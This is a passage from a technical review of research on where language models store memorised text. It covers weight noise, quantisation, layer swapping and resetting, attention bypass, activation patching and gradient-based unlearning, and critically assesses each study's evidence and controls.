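The effect of noise also depended on the type of text. In the first-generation OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, code and mathematics made up about 50% of the memorised passages without noise and 91% at the highest noise level, where prose and semi-structured text had mostly dropped out. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the shares hardly changed. If a comparison doesn't match memorised and control text by type, a difference between code and prose could therefore look like an effect of memorisation.

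Chen and colleagues infer "the existence of specific components for memorization" from the weaker recovery. But noise added after the first layer passes through every later layer, so memorised passages could be just as sensitive if recall depended slightly on all of them. To support the inference, an experimenter would have to disturb components one at a time and show that disturbing some of them affects memorised text much more than control text.

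Chen and colleagues then disabled attention heads one by one, replacing each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer, and counted how many tokens of a memorised passage changed. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, they listed the most important fifth of heads for each passage and compared the lists for pairs of passages from the same domain, such as code or legal text. On average, 68% of the heads that appeared in either list appeared in both, against 11% for random lists. The overlap between domains was 15%, and no head was in the top fifth for every domain.

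These figures show that similar passages rely on similar heads, but not that the heads are specific to memorisation, because Chen and colleagues measured importance only on memorised passages. A head that passes on information about preceding tokens might be just as important for a new passage of legal text. Testing this would require the same ablation on unmemorised passages from the same domain.

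### Sampling weights near the trained ones

Another approach replaces independent noise with a random walk that stays where the model still works well. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the parameters produce the same function. Its main quantity is the local learning coefficient. Suppose $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the trained model's. For small $\epsilon$, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

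$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient. The higher it is, the faster the set of acceptable settings shrinks as the loss requirement gets stricter. For a single weight $w$ with its minimum at zero, a loss of $w^2$ gives $\lambda = 1/2$, and the flatter loss $w^4$ gives $1/4$.

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network. Researchers instead estimate the coefficient with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a training-like procedure that starts from the trained weights $w^*$. At every step it moves the weights slightly downhill on a batch of data, adds Gaussian noise and pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. The estimate is

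$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[L(w)]$ is the average loss over the sampled weights, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the procedure avoids settings with a high loss.

This differs from MoPe because the size of the perturbation adapts to the loss. If the loss is quadratic with curvature $h$ along some direction, and the pull towards $w^*$ is negligible, the sampled weights have a variance of $1/(n\beta h)$ in that direction. The average rise in loss is then $\frac{1}{2}h \times 1/(n\beta h)$. The curvature cancels, so every curved direction adds exactly 1/2 to the coefficient and every flat direction adds nothing. The coefficient therefore depends on how many directions are curved, whereas the trace sums their curvatures. The two example blocks both had a trace of 8, so noise could not distinguish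 them, but block A has one curved direction and a coefficient of 0.5, while block B has four and a coefficient of 2.

A per-input version, proposed in the online article *Interpreting Complexity*, uses the same sampled weights but records the rise in loss on one input at a time. Under the same quadratic assumptions, the average score for an input $x$ is

$$\hat{\lambda}(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}\big(H_x H^{-1}\big),$$

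where $H_x$ is the Hessian for that input and $H$ is the average Hessian over the training set, provided that $H$ can be inverted. Dividing by the average curvature gives extra importance to directions that few other examples use. A direction on which all training examples depend equally adds 1/2 to the score of each. If only one example in 1,000 depends on a direction, the average curvature there is a thousandth of that example's own, and the direction adds 500 to its score. In practice the pull towards $w^*$ limits such extreme values. Still, this gives a reason to expect high scores for memorised examples without assuming that the loss around them is especially sharp.

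The article tested this on a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, with wrong labels on 10% of the training images. The network could learn those labels only by memorising them. The mislabelled images had clearly higher scores, and a linear classifier that used each image's loss during sampling identified them with more than 95% accuracy.

The evidence for language models is much weaker. The article describes a GPT-Neo model fine-tuned on simple children's stories and a few planted texts. It lists scores of 270 to 364 for four planted texts and 170 to 217 for seven ordinary stories. Three of the planted texts end in a repeated word or a string of code characters, so they are a poor match for the stories. The fourth is in ordinary English and had the lowest score of the four. The planted texts also had losses between 4.9 and 10.1 before sampling. If these are averages per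 token, even the lowest corresponds to a perplexity of about 140, far too high for a text that the model has memorised.

The per-input score still comes from moving all the weights, but a refined version can be restricted to part of the model. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) defines the coefficient for one component with respect to any chosen set of data, and applies it mainly to single attention heads. The sampling moves only that head's weights. The coefficients were tracked over training and formed clusters that matched the types of head the study had identified by other means.

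The study aimed to understand how heads specialise rather than to find memorised text, but the same method could compare a head's coefficient on memorised passages with its coefficient on control text. This would avoid some of the problems with weight scale, because the exact coefficient stays the same when an experimenter rescales the weights without changing the function. The estimate can still change, because the estimation procedure's step size and pull towards $w^*$ depend on ordinary distance between weights.

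### Turning noise into a map

Plain noise can also produce a map if the experimenter perturbs one block at a time. The first step is to collect a set $M$ of memorised passages and a set $C$ of control texts matched to them in kind and difficulty, and to confirm on the unperturbed model which passages it reproduces. For each block $b$, the experimenter draws noise $\varepsilon_b^{(k)}$ for that block's weights only, and measures the average rise in loss on each text over $K$ draws:

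$$R_b(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[L(w+\varepsilon_b^{(k)};x) - L(w;x)\big].$$

The block's score is the difference between the average rises on the two sets:

$$D_b = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x \in M} R_b(x) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} R_b(x).$$

Both sets should receive the same noise draws, and the noise should scale with the weights, for instance with a standard deviation of 5% of the typical weight magnitude in each matrix. Plotting $D_b$ against $b$ gives the map, and the variation between draws and between passages gives its margin of error.

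Noise in some blocks will raise the loss more on every kind of text. Noise in an early layer, for example, changes the input to all the layers after it. If the rise is ten times as large on both memorised and control text, the difference between them is also ten times as large, so $D_b$ could be high even though the relative effect is ordinary. One solution is to adjust the noise in each block until the loss on control text rises by a fixed amount, such as 0.1, and then compare the rise on memorised text. Repeating the comparison at several target values would show whether the ranking of blocks depends on the size of the noise.

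Adding noise to one layer at a time takes a moderate amount of compute. A model with 32 layers, 20 noise draws per layer and 2,000 texts needs $32 \times 20 \times 2{,}000 = 1.28$ million forward passes, plus 2,000 for the unperturbed model. With 64-token texts, that is about 82 million tokens, which a 7-billion-parameter model can process in a few hours on one data-centre GPU. Noise in a layer doesn't affect earlier layers, so saving their outputs would cut the work by roughly half. Perturbing attention heads individually with the same design takes about 41 million passes, because 32 heads in each layer give 1,024 blocks to test.

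No published study seems to have localised memorisation in a language model by adding noise to its weights or rounding them, though a narrower experiment in the appendix of another paper would be easy to miss. The closest study, *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), works layer by layer on language models trained to classify text, but resets and swaps layers instead of adding noise.

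*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) gives some evidence that such a map would vary between layers. The study trained an image classifier on photographs and on images of pure noise, which the classifier had to memorise. It then kept only the $k$ most important directions in one layer's weights, as measured by Fisher information, a stand-in for the Hessian. With about 45 directions left in the first layer, accuracy was close to its maximum on the photographs but below 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, the two accuracies rose together as $k$ increased, so the method could separate memorised images from ordinary ones in the first layer but not in the last. The results are limited evidence about transformers because they come from an image classifier, and removing directions disturbs the weights differently from adding noise.

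### Rounding to fewer bits

Rounding has a more practical motive, because developers routinely quantise trained models, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. Going from eight bits to four reduces the number of available values from 256 to 16. If the values are evenly spaced over the same range, the gaps become 17 times as wide and the variance of the rounding error almost 290 times as large. This is why eight-bit rounding usually does little damage, while four-bit rounding can do a lot.

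Sasi (2026), in *Bits and Memories*, measured what happens to extractable passages in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The passages came from the published lists of text that these models reproduce. Each model received 32 tokens and had to produce the next 32 exactly. Even before rounding, the models reproduced only 76% to 83% of the listed passages, so Sasi calculated what share of this initial rate survived. The fraction of memorised text retained at precision $q$ is

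$$m(q) = \frac{\text{extraction rate at } q}{\text{extraction rate before rounding}},$$

and the fraction of general capability retained is

$$c(q) = \frac{\text{perplexity before rounding}}{\text{perplexity at } q},$$

with perplexity measured on ordinary text from The Pile. Selectivity is the ratio of their logarithms, $s(q) = \log m(q)/\log c(q)$. A value above 1 means that extraction fell by a larger factor than capability.

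Sasi used one eight-bit format, INT8, and three four-bit formats, NF4, FP4 and RTN4. NF4 spaces its 16 values to suit weights with a bell-shaped distribution, and FP4 is a floating-point format. RTN4, which Sasi wrote independently as a check, rounds each weight to the nearest value on an evenly spaced grid.

| Model | Format | Memorised text retained, $m$ | Capability retained, $c$ | Selectivity |
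|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | INT8 | 0.971 | 0.983 | 1.7 |
| 160 million | NF4 | 0.389 | 0.708 | 2.7 |
| 160 million | FP4 | 0.233 | 0.578 | 2.7 |
| 410 million | INT8 | 0.971 | 0.989 | 2.6 |
| 410 million | NF4 | 0.273 | 0.579 | 2.4 |
| 410 million | RTN4 | 0.211 | 0.480 | 2.1 |
| 410 million | FP4 | 0.158 | 0.431 | 2.2 |
| 1 billion | INT8 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 1.5 |
| 1 billion | NF4 | 0.718 | 0.959 | 8.0 |
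| 1 billion | RTN4 | 0.600 | 0.910 | 5.4 |
| 1 billion | FP4 | 0.554 | 0.911 | 6.3 |

Selectivity was above 1 in every case. Sasi concludes that rounding removes memorised text faster than capability, but this depends on comparing two very different measures. Sasi also concludes that rounding is not a privacy defence, since the largest model still reproduced 72% of its passages under NF4. This conclusion is well supported for these models.

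The logarithm of a perplexity ratio is a difference in average loss per token. For the largest model under NF4, the loss on ordinary text rose by about 0.04 per token. Extraction, however, fails if any of the 32 tokens is wrong. Under NF4, 28% of the passages could no longer be extracted, and a 1% chance of error at each token would be enough to cause this if errors were independent. A selectivity of 8 is therefore possible even if the average memorised token is no more fragile than an ordinary one.

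Exact continuations can change almost completely while the loss stays steady, even when no memorised passages are involved. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a tiny change to the weights of a 77-million-parameter model partway through training, then trained the changed and unchanged versions on the same data for 200 steps. The loss on held-out text was almost the same, but the two versions gave identical greedy continuations for only 0.8% of prompts. The extra training steps amplified the initial change, so the experiment does not directly model rounding. To show a selective effect on memorised passages, Sasi would need to compare the rise in loss on those passages with the rise on matched control text.

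Sasi also reports that the fraction of memorised text that survives grows with model size, but under NF4 it fell from 0.39 in the smallest model to 0.27 in the middle one, then rose to 0.72 in the largest. General damage to the model explains these numbers better than size does. NF4 raised perplexity on The Pile by 41% for the smallest model, 73% for the middle one and 4% for the largest. Ranking all eight four-bit results by capability retained gives almost the same order as ranking them by memorised text retained. The only exception involves two results whose capability differs by 0.001.

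This pattern fits Sasi's suggestion that word-for-word recall depends on finely tuned weights. It doesn't support the further suggestion that memorisation and generalisation are partly separate in the weights, because each format rounded the whole model and the two measures declined together.

### Four-bit methods compared on planted secrets

In September 2026, Kapelinski and Kreutz asked whether the amount of private data that can be extracted from a model depends on the method used to round its weights to four bits. They fine-tuned five models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on emails from the Enron corporation and 100 canaries, which are fictitious emails containing random reference and account numbers. Each canary appeared in the training data between 3 and 100 times. After rounding the weights, they gave each model the opening of each canary and counted the canary as extracted if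 the first ten characters of the continuation were correct.

The experiments covered three rounding methods. Q4_K_M uses only the weights themselves. AWQ first runs a sample of text (the calibration corpus) through the model, then protects the weights that act on the largest inputs to each matrix. GPTQ also uses a calibration corpus, but rounds the weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over three training runs, the unrounded version reproduced 30.3% of the canaries, Q4_K_M 5.3%, and AWQ and GPTQ none. The gap between Q4_K_M and AWQ was larger on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In a single run, the unrounded version reproduced 30 of the 100 canaries, Q4_K_M 24 and AWQ 6.

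Kapelinski and Kreutz's measurements are good evidence that GPTQ does not erase fine-tuning wholesale. Erasure would be the simplest explanation for the loss of the canaries. If fine-tuning moved a weight by less than the gap between two permitted values, rounding may put it back where it started, and whatever the model learned from the canaries would disappear. Kapelinski and Kreutz measured how much of the fine-tuning change remained after GPTQ and found a median ratio of 1.02. A typical weight therefore kept all of its change, yet the model reproduced no canaries. The median does not show how widely the weights varied around it, and they report no such figure for AWQ.

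Three other controls tested alternative explanations. Rounding distorted the layers' outputs less on canary text than on ordinary text, with an error 0.50 to 0.99 times as large. The canaries did not produce extreme activations either. Their activations were only 1.16 times as peaked as those on ordinary text, and random noise of the same size changed 12% to 27% fewer tokens than rounding did. The software used for Q4_K_M was not responsible, because an eight-bit model run on it reproduced exactly the same canaries as the unrounded model.

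Rounding may still erase the canaries after lighter fine-tuning. LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights, changed the weights less. The LoRA models reproduced 23% to 28% of the canaries before rounding and none after four-bit rounding by either Q4_K_M or AWQ. When Kapelinski and Kreutz raised the learning rate tenfold on the 3-billion-parameter model, which made the changes larger, 25% of the canaries survived Q4_K_M and 7% survived AWQ.

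For full fine-tuning, they propose a different mechanism, in which rounding changes the next token when it raises the runner-up's score, relative to the first choice's, by more than the original gap between them. In the fixed wording of the canaries, the fine-tuned model's first choice had an average probability of 0.9999, and AWQ changed none of these choices. At the start of the secret number, the average probability was 0.71, and AWQ changed 78% of the first choices, while Q4_K_M changed 48%. On unseen Enron emails, the average probability was lower, at 0.55, but AWQ changed only 30% and Q4_K_M 17%. Low confidence alone therefore does not explain the damage to the secrets.

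That comparison is the closest either rounding study comes to a test with control text, but it has two weaknesses. First, the next word of an email is a poor match for a character in a random number. Second, the measurements appear to cover all 300 canaries from three runs, although the unrounded models reproduced only about 30% of them. Many of the changed tokens may therefore belong to secrets that were not extractable even before rounding. Kapelinski and Kreutz also found an unexplained exception in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where AWQ changed 90% of tokens in the fixed wording even though the model had been almost certain of them.

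Part of AWQ's advantage on the 1-billion-parameter model may come from damaging the model more overall. It raised perplexity on unseen emails by 12.3%, compared with 4.7% for Q4_K_M, which makes the rise in average loss about two and a half times as large. Overall damage is a harder explanation to apply to the 7-billion-parameter model, where AWQ cut extraction from 30% to 6% while raising perplexity by only 0.2% on emails and 4.4% on Wikipedia text. AWQ removed all the canaries whether the calibration corpus consisted of Wikipedia articles, Enron emails or the canaries themselves.

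Real personal data gave a much weaker signal. Kapelinski and Kreutz selected 100 email addresses, telephone numbers and similar details that occurred at most three times in the training emails, and 100 comparable ones from unseen emails. The unrounded 7-billion-parameter model completed 10 of the first group and 5 of the second, so about half of its apparent recall could have been guessing. After rounding with AWQ, the counts were 4 and 3. These counts are too small to show much about how rounding affects ordinary private data.

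Membership inference results depended on the choice of non-members. On the 1-billion-parameter model, no canary was extractable after AWQ, but an attack based on each text's least likely tokens had an AUC of 0.97 when the non-members were synthetic texts unlike the training data. When the non-members were unseen Enron emails, the AUC fell from 0.83 before rounding to 0.22 after it. This value, well below 0.5, means that the rounded model generally assigned lower probabilities to the canaries than to the unseen emails.

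Neither study locates the memorised text, because both round weights throughout the model. Rounding one layer at a time, while keeping the others at full precision, would let the same measurements show which layers the memorised text depends on. Plain rounding to the nearest value would be better for this than methods such as GPTQ, which would complicate the result by adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for each error.

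## Experiments that reset, swap or bypass whole layers

Rounding gives a layer weights that the model never had in training. An experimenter can instead use weights that worked in another model, either an earlier checkpoint or a similar model that did not memorise the items in question. Using a checkpoint produces a hybrid model in which layer $l$ has its weights from time $t$ in training and every other layer keeps its final weights.

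If the hybrid fails on memorised items but still does well on others, recall seems to depend on what layer $l$ learned after time $t$. Using an earlier checkpoint takes little extra compute, but it also undoes everything else the layer learned in that period. A twin model, trained the same way but without the memorised items, gives a cleaner comparison but requires a second training run.

### Rewinding and retraining layers in image classifiers

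Maini, Mozer and colleagues used this method on image classifiers in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). They gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images and trained each network until it predicted nearly all of those labels. Accuracy on the mislabelled images measures memorisation, and the correctly labelled images serve as controls.

Maini and colleagues tested earlier studies' conclusion that networks memorise in their last few layers. They rewound one layer at a time to its weights from each earlier epoch, or pass through the data. Rewinding the final layers had little effect on accuracy on the mislabelled images. The whole network had scored below 20% on these images until epoch 30 of 50, yet in general a single layer could be rewound to before that point without lowering the final accuracy. A few layers did matter, but their depth varied between architectures,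 and the correctly labelled images depended on much the same layers.

Rewinding a layer can also lower accuracy because its old weights don't suit the rest of the network. To check for this, Maini and colleagues reset a layer to its random starting weights, froze all the others and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network's accuracy at reproducing the wrong labels returned to nearly 100%, although the layer had been retrained without the mislabelled images. The frozen layers must therefore have contained enough information to recall the wrong labels.

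A failure to recover is harder to interpret, because several settings of a layer's weights may suit the correctly labelled images equally well, while only some of them allow recall of the mislabelled ones. In one network for recognising handwritten digits, accuracy on mislabelled images rose above 70% during retraining of the fifth layer but fell below 10% by the end, so the final figure alone would have made the layer look essential.

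Maini and colleagues then searched for individual neurons, or whole channels in convolutional layers, that might be responsible for memorisation. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images, they kept removing the neuron with the most influence on that image relative to the rest of the training set, until the network's prediction changed. This took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The neurons were scattered over many layers, with a similar distribution for both kinds of image. Maini and colleagues conclude that a small number of neurons, spread across the network, are responsible for memorisation.

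The low count could also mean that memorised predictions are easier to overturn. If a picture of a cat is mislabelled, features learned from thousands of other cats oppose the label instead of supporting it, so a small disturbance may be enough to change the prediction back to "cat". The number of neurons that can break a prediction may therefore differ from the number that store it.

Training can be designed to make memorisation easier to locate. In another experiment, Maini and colleagues reserved some neurons for particular training images, which ordinary training does not do, and switched those neurons off after training. On one dataset, this cut accuracy on mislabelled images from 99.3% to 3.1%, while accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%.

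### Swapping layers in text classifiers

In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov applied a similar design to 12 language classification tasks, ranging from judging whether one sentence follows from another to sorting news by topic. They gave wrong labels to 15% of the training examples in each task and fine-tuned four small 12-layer language models (BERT, OPT, Pythia and GPT-Neo). They also fine-tuned a second copy of each model on the original labels, with the same starting weights and random seeds.

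They scored the layers with four techniques. Layer swapping replaces layers with those of the twin. Layer retraining resets layers to their values before fine-tuning, then trains them on correctly labelled examples. The gradient technique measures how much each layer's weights would have to change for the model to forget the wrong labels. Probing trains a small classifier on each layer's output to tell mislabelled examples from the rest, and scores the layer by how much better its classifier does than the previous layer's.

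Swapping had a clearly selective effect. The error on correctly labelled examples averaged only 0.3% across all the swaps, while the loss of memorised labels depended on how many layers they swapped and where. These are the results for OPT on two tasks, as a share of the loss from swapping all 12 layers:

| Layers swapped | Entailment between sentences | Sentiment of film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
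| 1–3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10–12 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1–6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 7–12 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1–12 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For most combinations of model and task, swapping any single layer lost less than 15% of the memorised labels. For OPT on the entailment task, some memorised labels survived all 12 single-layer swaps. If every label had been lost in at least one swap, the 12 losses would add up to at least 100%, but they add up to no more than 80%, even allowing for rounding. This rules out the possibility that each example depended on one layer, with different examples depending on different layers.

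Swapping six layers at once also partly tests whether half the layers are sufficient to retain the wrong labels. After layers 7 to 12 are swapped, only the lower half comes from the model that learned the wrong labels, but the hybrid still retains about 70% of those labels on the entailment task. The opposite hybrid, which takes only its upper half from that model, retains about 20%. The lower half is therefore close to sufficient on this task, although no single layer is necessary for most of the labels.

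To see why early layers mattered more, Dankers and Titov tracked the examples' vectors from layer to layer. The vectors of mislabelled examples started near their true class and moved gradually towards the assigned one. Replacing the bottom six layers prevented this shift on every task, while replacing the top six prevented it on only a few. The shift happened later on tasks where the model generalised better to new examples, with a rank correlation of 0.75. It was also gradual in a 24-layer model, but there the middle layers mattered more than the late ones.

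The techniques only partly agreed. Swapping and retraining ranked the layers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.91, but swapping correlated less with gradients (0.68) and probing (0.32). Swapping and retraining were also much more accurate than the other techniques in a test where Dankers and Titov had confined memorisation to known layers.

*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* warns that both techniques are better at ruling layers out than at showing which are crucial. It also cautions that models may memorise long passages differently from wrong labels. Reciting a passage takes dozens of correct predictions in a row, while a wrong label is a single choice among a few classes.

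### Leaked mathematics answers in Qwen2.5

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, reset layers to study answers that Qwen2.5-Math, a family of language models for mathematics, had probably seen in pre-training. Given part of a question from certain public benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model could often complete the question and answer it. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn rewards, raised its benchmark scores even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Yan, Li and colleagues argue that this training made the model rely more on memorised answers. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards.

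Yan and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning and reset the MLP weights in layers 18 to 20 to their values in the base model, before this training. Accuracy on leaked questions fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on MinervaMath. Resetting layers 21 and 22 instead caused smaller falls of 6 and 10 percentage points on the two benchmarks. On LiveMathBench, which shows no sign of leakage, they report that accuracy stayed at 70% under all the resets. However, the LiveMathBench questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after reinforcement learning were more sensitive to the resets, so the damage was not confined to leaked answers.

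The effect was much larger in the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Resetting layers 18 to 20 cut its accuracy on 38 leaked questions from 39.5% to 2.6%, or from 15 correct answers to one. A fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few questions. But Yan and colleagues report an uncontaminated comparison only for the larger model, so the reset may have damaged the smaller model's general mathematical ability. They also don't give the smaller base model's accuracy on the 38 questions. If it was well above 2.6%, the reset did more than undo the effect of reinforcement learning.

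The experiment can't show where pre-training stored the answers, because the base model had already seen them and resetting three layers to its weights removed only the changes made by reinforcement learning. The larger base model already scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions, which is surprising because Yan and colleagues had selected questions that the base model got wrong. Random variation between attempts may explain part of the discrepancy, but the label "leaked" is evidently noisy.

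The evidence comes from one model family, Qwen2.5, and Yan and colleagues do not present it as evidence about language models in general. Qwen3-8B showed weaker signs of leakage and a different pattern across layers. A Llama and an OLMo model showed no signs of leakage, so the claim could not be tested on them.

### Damage from mismatched layers

Like the attention head in Pythia, a layer may be necessary for recall without storing any of the passage. A middle layer might only carry a signal from an early layer, which detects the passage, to a late layer, which supplies the next word. Resetting the middle layer may then break recall because its earlier weights don't pass on the signal in a form the late layer can use.

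The mismatch alone can do harm. For example, a model might have two layers, each of which multiplies its input by a single weight. Both weights are 1 early in training and −1 at the end. The early and final models compute the same function, returning the input unchanged, but a hybrid with one early weight and one final weight reverses the sign of every output.

The Qwen2.5 experiments contain a likely example. On leaked MinervaMath questions, accuracy was 50% for the base model and 88% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy was 32%, lower than both, when Yan and colleagues kept the new weights only in layers 21 and 22 and reset the others. Filling layers 18 to 20 with random weights also cut accuracy on leaked MATH-500 questions to 34%, but this shows only that the model needs working layers there.

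Control text will reveal a mismatch between layers that harms all text equally, but not one that harms memorised text more because exact recall is more fragile. Retraining is a better check. An experimenter could reset layers 18 to 20 in Qwen2.5, freeze the others and retrain the reset layers on uncontaminated mathematics. If the leaked answers came back, the frozen layers contained enough information to produce them. Taking replacement weights from a closely matched twin model also reduces the mismatch. Dankers and Titov's twins shared their starting weights and random seeds, and the low error on correctly labelled examples suggests that their layers fitted together well.

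### Bypassing attention

Another way to disable part of a layer without introducing old weights is to bypass its attention. If $A$ is the matrix of a head's attention weights and the rows of $V$ hold the information available from each position, the head computes $AV$. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, replaced $A$ with the identity matrix, so that every position received only its own information:

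$$AV \;\longrightarrow\; IV = V.$$

They did this for all the heads in one layer at a time. Setting the attention output to zero would be simpler, but the next MLP would then receive inputs unlike those it had in training, and Menta and colleagues say this makes the model produce gibberish. The bypass disrupts the model less because each head still contributes a vector similar to those it produced in training. It leaves the trained weights unchanged, although the matrices that compute $A$ no longer affect the output.

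Menta and colleagues tested six GPT-Neo and Pythia models, with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, on about 15,000 memorised passages per model family. In the smallest GPT-Neo model, bypassing attention in any single layer in the last quarter of the model sharply reduced recall, with little loss on benchmarks of reasoning and language understanding. Bypassing attention in an early layer almost eliminated recall, but reduced benchmark accuracy to chance and made the model's text incoherent. The pattern was similar in the larger models, though late bypasses reduced their recall less. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is primarily responsible for memorisation.

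These results suggest that bypassing late attention is more selective. They don't show that early attention is less important for recall, since bypassing it also stopped recall. Even the difference in selectivity is uncertain, because the comparison has the same weakness as Sasi's. It compares exact matches over 32 or 50 tokens with a less demanding measure, in this case benchmarks that mostly require one choice or one word. Menta and colleagues also counted how many individual tokens were correct, but one wrong token in a generated passage can cause errors in all the tokens after it. Comparing losses, calculated with the true preceding tokens as context, would avoid both problems.

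Menta and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They show that a bypass changes the last token's vector after one layer by at most

$$(1+\lVert W\rVert)\,M\,(1-\alpha)+e,$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention weight that the token gives to itself, $M$ is the largest distance between its vector and an earlier token's, $W$ is a linear approximation to the MLP, and $e$ allows for the error in that approximation. A second bound suggests that the change can grow as it passes through later layers, which would explain why early bypasses do more damage. But an upper limit on the damage doesn't show how large the damage is, and the second derivation changes only the last token's vector, whereas a real bypass changes the vectors at all positions that draw on earlier ones.

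### Patching activations and the decision to recall

Activation patching also leaves the weights unchanged. The experimenter saves a component's output on one prompt and substitutes it for the same component's output on another. If the model's answer changes, the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. That information may come from the prompts themselves or from weights in an earlier layer, so a successful patch doesn't show that the component's own weights store the answer. By contrast, a weight reset changes how the component processes every prompt.

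In their Qwen2.5 experiments, Yan and colleagues also inserted activations from the model after reinforcement learning into the base model. Accuracy on leaked questions recovered well when they patched MLPs in this way at any depth up to layer 20, but dropped at layer 21. Patching alone therefore didn't single out layers 18 to 20, which they chose partly based on other measurements.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, used patching to separate the start of a passage's recall from its continuation. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters reproduced perfectly, and shortened each prompt until the model no longer followed the training text. Adding one more token could then return the model to the memorised text.

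To study the decision, Lasy and colleagues paired each shortened prompt, where the model failed to predict the memorised token, with a similar prompt from an unmemorised passage where it did predict that token. To study continuation, they compared the shortened prompt followed by the memorised token with the same prompt followed by the token the model preferred. In one pair, the first prompt described Fazalur Rehman as "a Pakistani field", which led to "hockey", and the second described him as "a Pakistani politician".

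Lasy and colleagues then searched for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between heads and MLPs that could reproduce at least 85% of the difference between the prompts. To save computation, they used gradients to estimate the effect of each patch. The smallest circuit for the decision had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total, and the smallest for continuation had 14. Patching the decision circuit also stopped continuation, reducing the share of prompts for which the model predicted the memorised token from 97% to about 13%. The continuation circuit reproduced only 41% of the effect on the decision. They infer that the mechanism that starts recall can also maintain it, but that the one that maintains recall cannot start it.

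The continuation circuit may have little to do with memory. Its paired prompts differ only in their last token, and most competent models would continue "a Pakistani field" with "hockey". The 14 connections could simply be the route by which the last token affects the next prediction. This objection applies less to the decision circuit, but that circuit's size depended heavily on the measure and the direction of patching, ranging from 141 connections to 5,614 (17% of the total). It also worked poorly when Lasy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of activations from the paired prompts.

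In other kinds of text, the continuation circuit was better at stopping recall than at causing it. On code from GitHub, patching it to block recall reduced the share of memorised next tokens from 77.6% to 10.2%, while patching it to induce recall raised the share only from 9.9% to 12.8%. Lasy and colleagues suggest that blocking may work by promoting other tokens, without acting on memorisation specifically.

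They also propose that a compact trigger starts recall while the passages are spread through the model. Their experiments support the trigger more directly than the spread-out storage, which they infer from earlier work on gradients. If they are right, disabling the trigger could stop a model from reciting a passage but leave the passage in the weights, and a different prompt or further training might make the model recite it again.

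## Gradients and loss curvature as measures of sensitivity

A researcher can calculate the slope and curvature of the loss without changing any weights. This takes less compute than perturbing blocks one at a time, because one forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every weight. But the researcher still has to edit the weights identified this way to learn whether recall depends on them.

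### Gradients of memorised passages

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, compared gradients on memorised and unmemorised text in the smallest GPT-Neo model, with 125 million parameters and 12 layers. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of 13,450 passages from The Pile. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 passages, which formed the memorised set. The unmemorised set was the 12,422 passages for which it reproduced at most the first ten of those tokens correctly.

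For 50 passages from each set, they computed the gradient of the loss on the last 50 tokens and scored each matrix by the largest absolute gradient among its weights. The control passages had larger gradients overall, as expected. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's raw score is $-(1-p)$. This is −0.7 at a probability of 0.3 and only −0.01 at 0.99, so a memorised passage produces very small gradients in all the weights.

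More surprisingly, a larger share of the gradient fell in the lower layers for memorised passages than for other passages, with partly memorised passages in between. The paper is inconsistent about absolute sizes. According to the abstract, lower-layer gradients are larger for memorised passages, but according to a figure caption they are smaller, so it is safer to conclude only that the shares differ. The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0) stood out.

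Stoehr and colleagues then trained the model to forget memorised passages by minimising

$$-L(w; x) + D(w, w_0),$$

where the first term raises the loss on a memorised passage $x$, and $D$ penalises any departure from the original model's predictions on control passages. They selected the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients on this objective and took ten training steps on those weights alone. The table gives the average number of tokens, out of 50, that matched the original continuation before the first mismatch.

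| Weights tuned | Memorised passages | Control passages |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.9 | 45.1 |
| 0.1% with the largest gradients | 26.8 | 45.8 |
| Random 0.1% | 49.8 | 44.9 |

On average the model still reproduced more than half of each continuation, although the abstract describes the passages as unlearned. The effect was still selective, and exact matching doesn't explain that selectivity, because the control continuations were easier to disturb. When Stoehr and colleagues replaced one prompt token with a random one, the model lost 12 matching tokens on memorised passages and 33 on control passages.

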